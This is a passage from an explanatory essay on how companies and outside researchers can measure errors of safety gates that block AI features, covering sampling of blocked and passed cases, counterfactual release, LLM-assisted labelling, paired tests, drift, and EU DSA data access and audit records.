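Privacy is a bigger obstacle when the input is personal. If a phone declines to summarise a message from its owner's doctor, the owner has not thereby agreed to let a stranger read the message to check the gate. European privacy law requires companies to minimise the personal data they process. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), from the board of EU privacy regulators, add that a very large platform or search engine that identifies systemic risks will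 probably also need a formal data protection impact assessment. A company could recruit volunteers, or run both the feature and the check on the phone and collect only a tally. However, the tally would depend on labels assigned by software, which someone would also have to check.

### Letting a few blocked cases through

To learn how people react, a company has to run some cases that its gate would have blocked. Manapat's *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* explains how the payments company Stripe did this with suspected fraud. Stripe's model scored each payment and blocked those above 50. When engineers retrained a model on a later year's payments, it performed much worse because the earlier model had blocked the most obvious fraud, leaving few examples to learn from.

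The simplest remedy is to let through a random 5% of the payments the model would have blocked. In Manapat's invented example, 100,000 of 1,000,000 payments score above the blocking threshold of 50. The company releases 5,000 of them, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent, so 80% of the model's blocks are correct. Each released payment represents 20 that scored above the threshold, which implies that 80,000 of those were fraudulent. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments scored below the threshold, so the model catches 80,000 of 90,000, or 89%.

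It also means accepting 4,000 frauds to get a measurement. Manapat's better version releases more payments just above the threshold, where the model's predictions are least certain, and almost none with scores near 100. A payment released with probability *q* counts as 1/*q* payments. The risk team can set a budget for deliberate losses, such as $10,000 a month, and the engineers choose release rates to fit it.

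Stripe can calculate the cost of a bad payment, but no one can sensibly budget for polls beside reports of a death. An AI feature should therefore release only cases where a mistake would do little harm, such as a summary for a search about filing a tax form. The results then apply only to such cases, because the test gives no information about kinds of input that have no chance of release. Very small chances of release also make the estimate less reliable. A case released with a chance of one in 1,000 counts as 1,000 cases, so one unusual result can change the whole estimate substantially.

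### Four hundred blocks and four hundred passes

Suppose a gate blocks 20,000 of 1,000,000 requests. Reviewers use shadow generation to label a random 400 of the blocked requests, and they also label a random 400 of the 980,000 that passed.

| | Errors in the sample | Estimate for all requests | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blocks** | 240 of 400 were harmless | 12,000 wrong blocks | about 11,000 to 13,000 |
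| **Passes** | 1 of 400 was harmful | 2,450 misses | about 60 to 13,600 |

The first result is quite precise. About 60% of the blocks were wrong, give or take 5 percentage points. The second is nearly useless. The gate correctly blocked about 8,000 harmful requests, so its under-blocking rate is below 1% if it missed 60 and 63% if it missed 13,600. Overall accuracy would barely differ, at 98.8% in the first case and 97.4% in the second.

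*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) gives a similar example from a simulation using 1.7 million comments from news sites. A filter based on ten keywords classified about 95% of comments correctly but caught only 33% of the toxic ones.

Labeling more passes at random improves the estimate slowly. To estimate the 2,450 misses to within 20%, reviewers would need to label about 38,000 passes, nearly all of them harmless. It is better to sample more heavily where misses are likely. Suppose 2,000 of the misses are among the 20,000 passes that scored just under the threshold. A random sample of 400 passes would include only about eight from that group. If reviewers instead label 100 passes from that group and 300 from the other 960,000, they should find about ten misses in the first sample and probably none in the second.

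That raises the lower end of the range from 60 to about 1,000. The upper end barely moves, because 300 harmless passes can't rule out a miss rate of around 1% among the remaining 960,000 requests, or about 9,600 misses. Lowering the upper end takes more labels, but sampling by score makes better use of them. With 10,000 labels, a random sample would find about 25 misses and put the total between 1,600 and 3,600. Using 1,000 of those labels on the high-scoring group would find about 104 misses and narrow the range to roughly 1,950 to 3,200.

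The estimate stays unbiased because each miss counts for the number of passes it represents, which is 20 in the high-scoring group and about 107 in the rest. The 100 misses in the first group and 4 in the second therefore give an estimate of about 2,400 misses (100 × 20 + 4 × 107). Wei and colleagues stress that a poor score makes this method less efficient but can't bias the estimate, as long as people supply the labels. At best, the method halved the number of labels they needed.

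*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. In production, sampling by score as well as by views put 6 to 11 times as many violating posts in the sample. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, it narrowed the range by about 46%. Relying too heavily on the score made the range almost three times as wide, presumably because a few low-scoring violations then carried very large weights. Pinterest uses the system to measure harmful content that people saw, which corresponds to misses, but a company could sample its blocks in the same way.

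Labelling 10,000 cases is affordable because a language model does most of it, at about 5% of the cost of human review. Its mistakes matter most when harm is rare. If one post in 1,000 breaks a rule and the labeller wrongly flags one harmless post in 1,000, about half of its flags are false. Dobi and colleagues correct for this with a standard formula. If *m* is the share the labeller flags, *f* the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags and *r* the share of harmful ones it catches:

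true rate = (*m* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

If a labeller flags 0.5% of passes, with *f* = 0.25% and *r* = 90%, the true rate is about 0.28%. That corresponds to about 2,700 misses, compared with 4,900 without the correction. People still have to label a random part of the sample themselves to find *f* and *r*.

### When the reviewers disagree

The range of 5 points around 60% covers only the chance involved in which blocks were sampled. It doesn't cover disagreement over which blocks were harmless, which is common. Suppose three reviewers label each of the 400 blocks. All three call 180 harmless and 100 harmful, and they split on the other 120. A majority vote might still produce 240 harmless blocks, but the share of blocks that were wrong could be anywhere from 45%, if none of the split cases count as harmless, to 75%, if all of them do.

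Disagreement among reviewers also sets a rough limit on how well a gate can perform. If careful reviewers agree with each other on 85% of cases, their labels can do little to improve a gate that already agrees with them on 84%. A company should therefore report errors on the unanimous cases separately, because better software could fix those errors.

### Changing only the context

A random sample may contain very few examples of a particular context error, so engineers can test for it directly by writing pairs of inputs that differ in a single respect.

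In some pairs, the two sentences should get different verdicts. A quiz is fine beside "The striker shot wide" but not beside "The gunman shot a striker." A gate that reacts only to the word "shot" will treat both alike and get one wrong. The engineers should count a pair as correct only if both verdicts are right, since a gate that blocks everything would get half the sentences right but none of the pairs.

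In other pairs of requests, the gate should give both versions the same verdict. Suppose engineers write 500 harmless requests twice, once about a Jewish wedding and once about a Methodist one. The gate blocks only the Jewish version in 35 pairs and only the Methodist version in 5. If the religion made no difference, those 40 pairs should split about evenly, and a 35-to-5 split would almost never happen by chance. Hu and colleagues ran a similar test from outside Google by asking about the same foods and medicines with the word "safe" and with the word "unsafe".

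Paired tests can show that a gate reacts to a detail it should ignore, but they don't measure how many real requests contain that detail. They also cover only mistakes that somebody has thought of, and few people would have thought to test whether a classifier would label an article about a Samsung phone as drug content.

### By topic, by group and over time

A company can use the same sample to compare topics, provided it records the topic of each case and weights the cases correctly. But splitting the sample leaves few cases per topic. If the 400 blocks divide evenly among 20 topics, each topic has 20, and an error rate of 60% carries a margin of about 21 points. With 20 topics, one or two will look unusual by chance. Drawing extra cases is worthwhile for subjects where errors would do the most harm, such as health, and for articles about minorities. Finding out whether the gate blocks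 some groups of users more often is harder, because the company may not know which users belong to those groups and may have good reasons not to ask.

Any result also goes out of date. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) describes this problem in safety classifiers, whose built-in policy stays fixed after training while people's requests change. Tracking the block rate for each topic is an easy way to spot a possible change because it needs no labels. An advertiser that did this would have noticed the jump in blocked news in March 2020 within days. A jump can come from a change in the news or in the gate, so reviewers then need to check a fresh sample.

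Changes to the software need their own check. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends first running a new system in shadow mode, where it records what it would have done while the old one stays in charge, and then giving it a small part of the traffic. For a gate, this reduces the reviewing needed to compare versions. If the old and new versions disagree on 3,000 of 1,000,000 requests, reviewers only need to sample from those 3,000 to find out which version is better. Updating the generative model also calls for a check, even if the gate stays the same, because once the model stops making a certain mistake, blocks that used to prevent it become wrong.

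*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a checker that looks for repeated boilerplate to catch fabricated text. On its first day in shadow mode, the checker raised a false alarm over a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately repeated. The developers fixed the rule that day, before it could block anything, and the checker then ran for 26 days without an alarm. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since the daily chance of an alarm could still be as high as 11%. Without any alarms, the developers also couldn't see whether the checker catches real fabrications in use.

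### What outsiders can test

People outside the company don't have access to the gate's scores, blocked cases or shadow outputs. They can sometimes read a vendor's labels in a page's code, but Smith and colleagues found usable ones on only 55 of the 250 popular news sites they visited. IAS and DoubleVerify store many of their labels as strings of digits, which the researchers could decode only with help from a demand-side platform (DSP). Advertisers may still receive a label when the page shows none, because vendors also send ratings directly from their servers to DSPs. Even a readable label doesn't show which advertisers acted on it.

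Comparing vendors' labels on the same page can reveal that one of them is wrong, but not which. A publisher can do better by having people label a random sample of its own articles and comparing the results with each vendor's ratings.

For AI features, the main method is to send controlled queries. Xu and colleagues typed theirs one character at a time, with random pauses, so that Google would be less likely to detect that a program was sending them. The queries all came from Northern Virginia and from browsers with no history, so the results don't show what a logged-in user or someone in another country would get. The activation rate also depends on how searches are counted. Some trended on several days, and counting each only once raised the rate from 13.7% to 16%.

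The hardest part is telling a block from all the other reasons why nothing appeared.

| Possible reason | How to check |
|---|---|
| The feature failed or timed out | Repeat the search at different times |
| The company's software detected a bot | Run some of the searches by hand in an ordinary browser |
| The tester's software overlooked the feature | Compare its results with screenshots |
| The company thought the feature wouldn't help | Compare with searches of the same form on a harmless subject |
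| A gate blocked it | Look for a notice, or for hidden output in the page's code |

Repeating a test takes little effort and makes random failure a less likely explanation for a missing feature. If random failures hide a feature 10% of the time, it will be missing from all three of three independent tries only once in 1,000.

The comparison with harmless searches gives a rough block rate. Suppose overviews appear for 50% of "who is" searches about actors but only 20% of those about senators. If the searches are otherwise alike, something about politics removed 60% of the overviews that would have appeared. That is a large assumption, because senators may have fewer good web pages about them or may have been in the news that week. Without a notice or hidden text, even a careful comparison can't show whether the difference came from a gate or from the ordinary judgment of whether a summary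 would help.

### Researcher access in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) should let researchers ask for the missing data, but its access rules don't seem to cover verification vendors, which are neither platforms nor search engines. The DSA applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. These include Google and Bing, and the Commission added ChatGPT as a search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

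The European Commission (2025) describes two routes by which researchers can get data. One, under Article 40(12) of the DSA, gives researchers who are independent of commercial interests access to data that is already public. AlgorithmWatch collected its German election searches through an interface that Google provides under the DSA. The interface makes collection easier, but it reveals no more about blocked cases than the results pages do.

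Article 40(4) covers data that isn't public, which could include a gate's logs. Researchers must be studying systemic risks in the EU, such as effects on elections or fundamental rights, and a national regulator must approve their request. Companies must publish catalogues of the data they hold, but according to the regulation on EUR-Lex, these needn't be complete and don't limit what researchers may request. A researcher could therefore ask Google for block rates on election searches even if no catalogue lists them.

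The second route opened on October 28, 2025, and has been slow. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that by May 2026 researchers had filed almost 50 requests and nobody had received any data. One team applied for TikTok data on the first day and got its answer the following February. *If at first you don't succeed* (DSA Observatory, 2026) reports that the application failed on five of seven points, including proof of the team's independence and data security, although two team members had taken part in a pilot of the process. Those two objections concerned the applicants, not the data, so a better-prepared team might succeed. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a September talk that still described the access rules as helpful but imperfect.

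The DSA also requires these companies to publish yearly risk assessments and outside audits. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, introduced a public library that lets people search these documents with an AI assistant. The companies write the risk assessments themselves, so an outsider still depends on what they choose to measure. Companies must also report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated tools, but this duty applies to content moderation and probably doesn't cover a gate on the company's own summaries. Even for moderation, Wei and colleagues warn that the law doesn't define accuracy, so a company could report the 95% and leave out the 33%.

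### Records for an audit

Whoever gets access can audit only what the company has kept. For each decision, or at least for a random sample that includes passes, the log should contain:

- the score, the threshold and the verdict;
- a reason code, with separate codes for "too risky", "low confidence", "not useful" and "failed to generate";
- the versions of the gate, the written policy and the generative model;
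- the topic, language and country;
- the chance that the case had of entering the sample or of random release.

The reason code matters most to outsiders. With a reason code, Google could have shown within minutes whether a fault or a policy had stopped AI Mode from saying who won in 2020. Publishing the code for every search might help people get around a gate against dangerous requests. That risk is a weak reason to withhold the codes from auditors or to avoid publishing monthly totals by topic. Version numbers let an auditor connect a jump in blocks to a particular update. Nobody can weight the sample correctly without the last item.

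Pinterest keeps most of this for its daily samples, along with the labels and the model's reasons for them. When a figure changes, staff can trace the difference to particular posts. The samples contain posts but no user identities, and Pinterest restricts access to them and limits how long it keeps them. A company with a gate on private messages would have to keep less, perhaps only the codes and totals.

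Smith and colleagues also want publishers to be able to appeal against a rating. A publisher can't appeal against a block it doesn't know about, so the vendor would have to show it the ratings and the reasons for them. For breaking news, the vendor has to answer within hours. With AI features, the people who need to appeal are often those harmed when the gate lets a feature run, as the Guardian was by Microsoft's poll. They need a way to get the feature off a page quickly.

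Appeals turn up errors that a sample would miss, but they can't replace a sample. People mostly appeal decisions they think are wrong, so a 90% success rate on appeals doesn't mean that 90% of blocks were mistakes. Nor does a small number of appeals mean there were few errors. At Pinterest, the amount of harmful content that people saw was only weakly related to the number of confirmed user reports. A person should decide each appeal, because running the same classifier on the same article will usually produce the same result.
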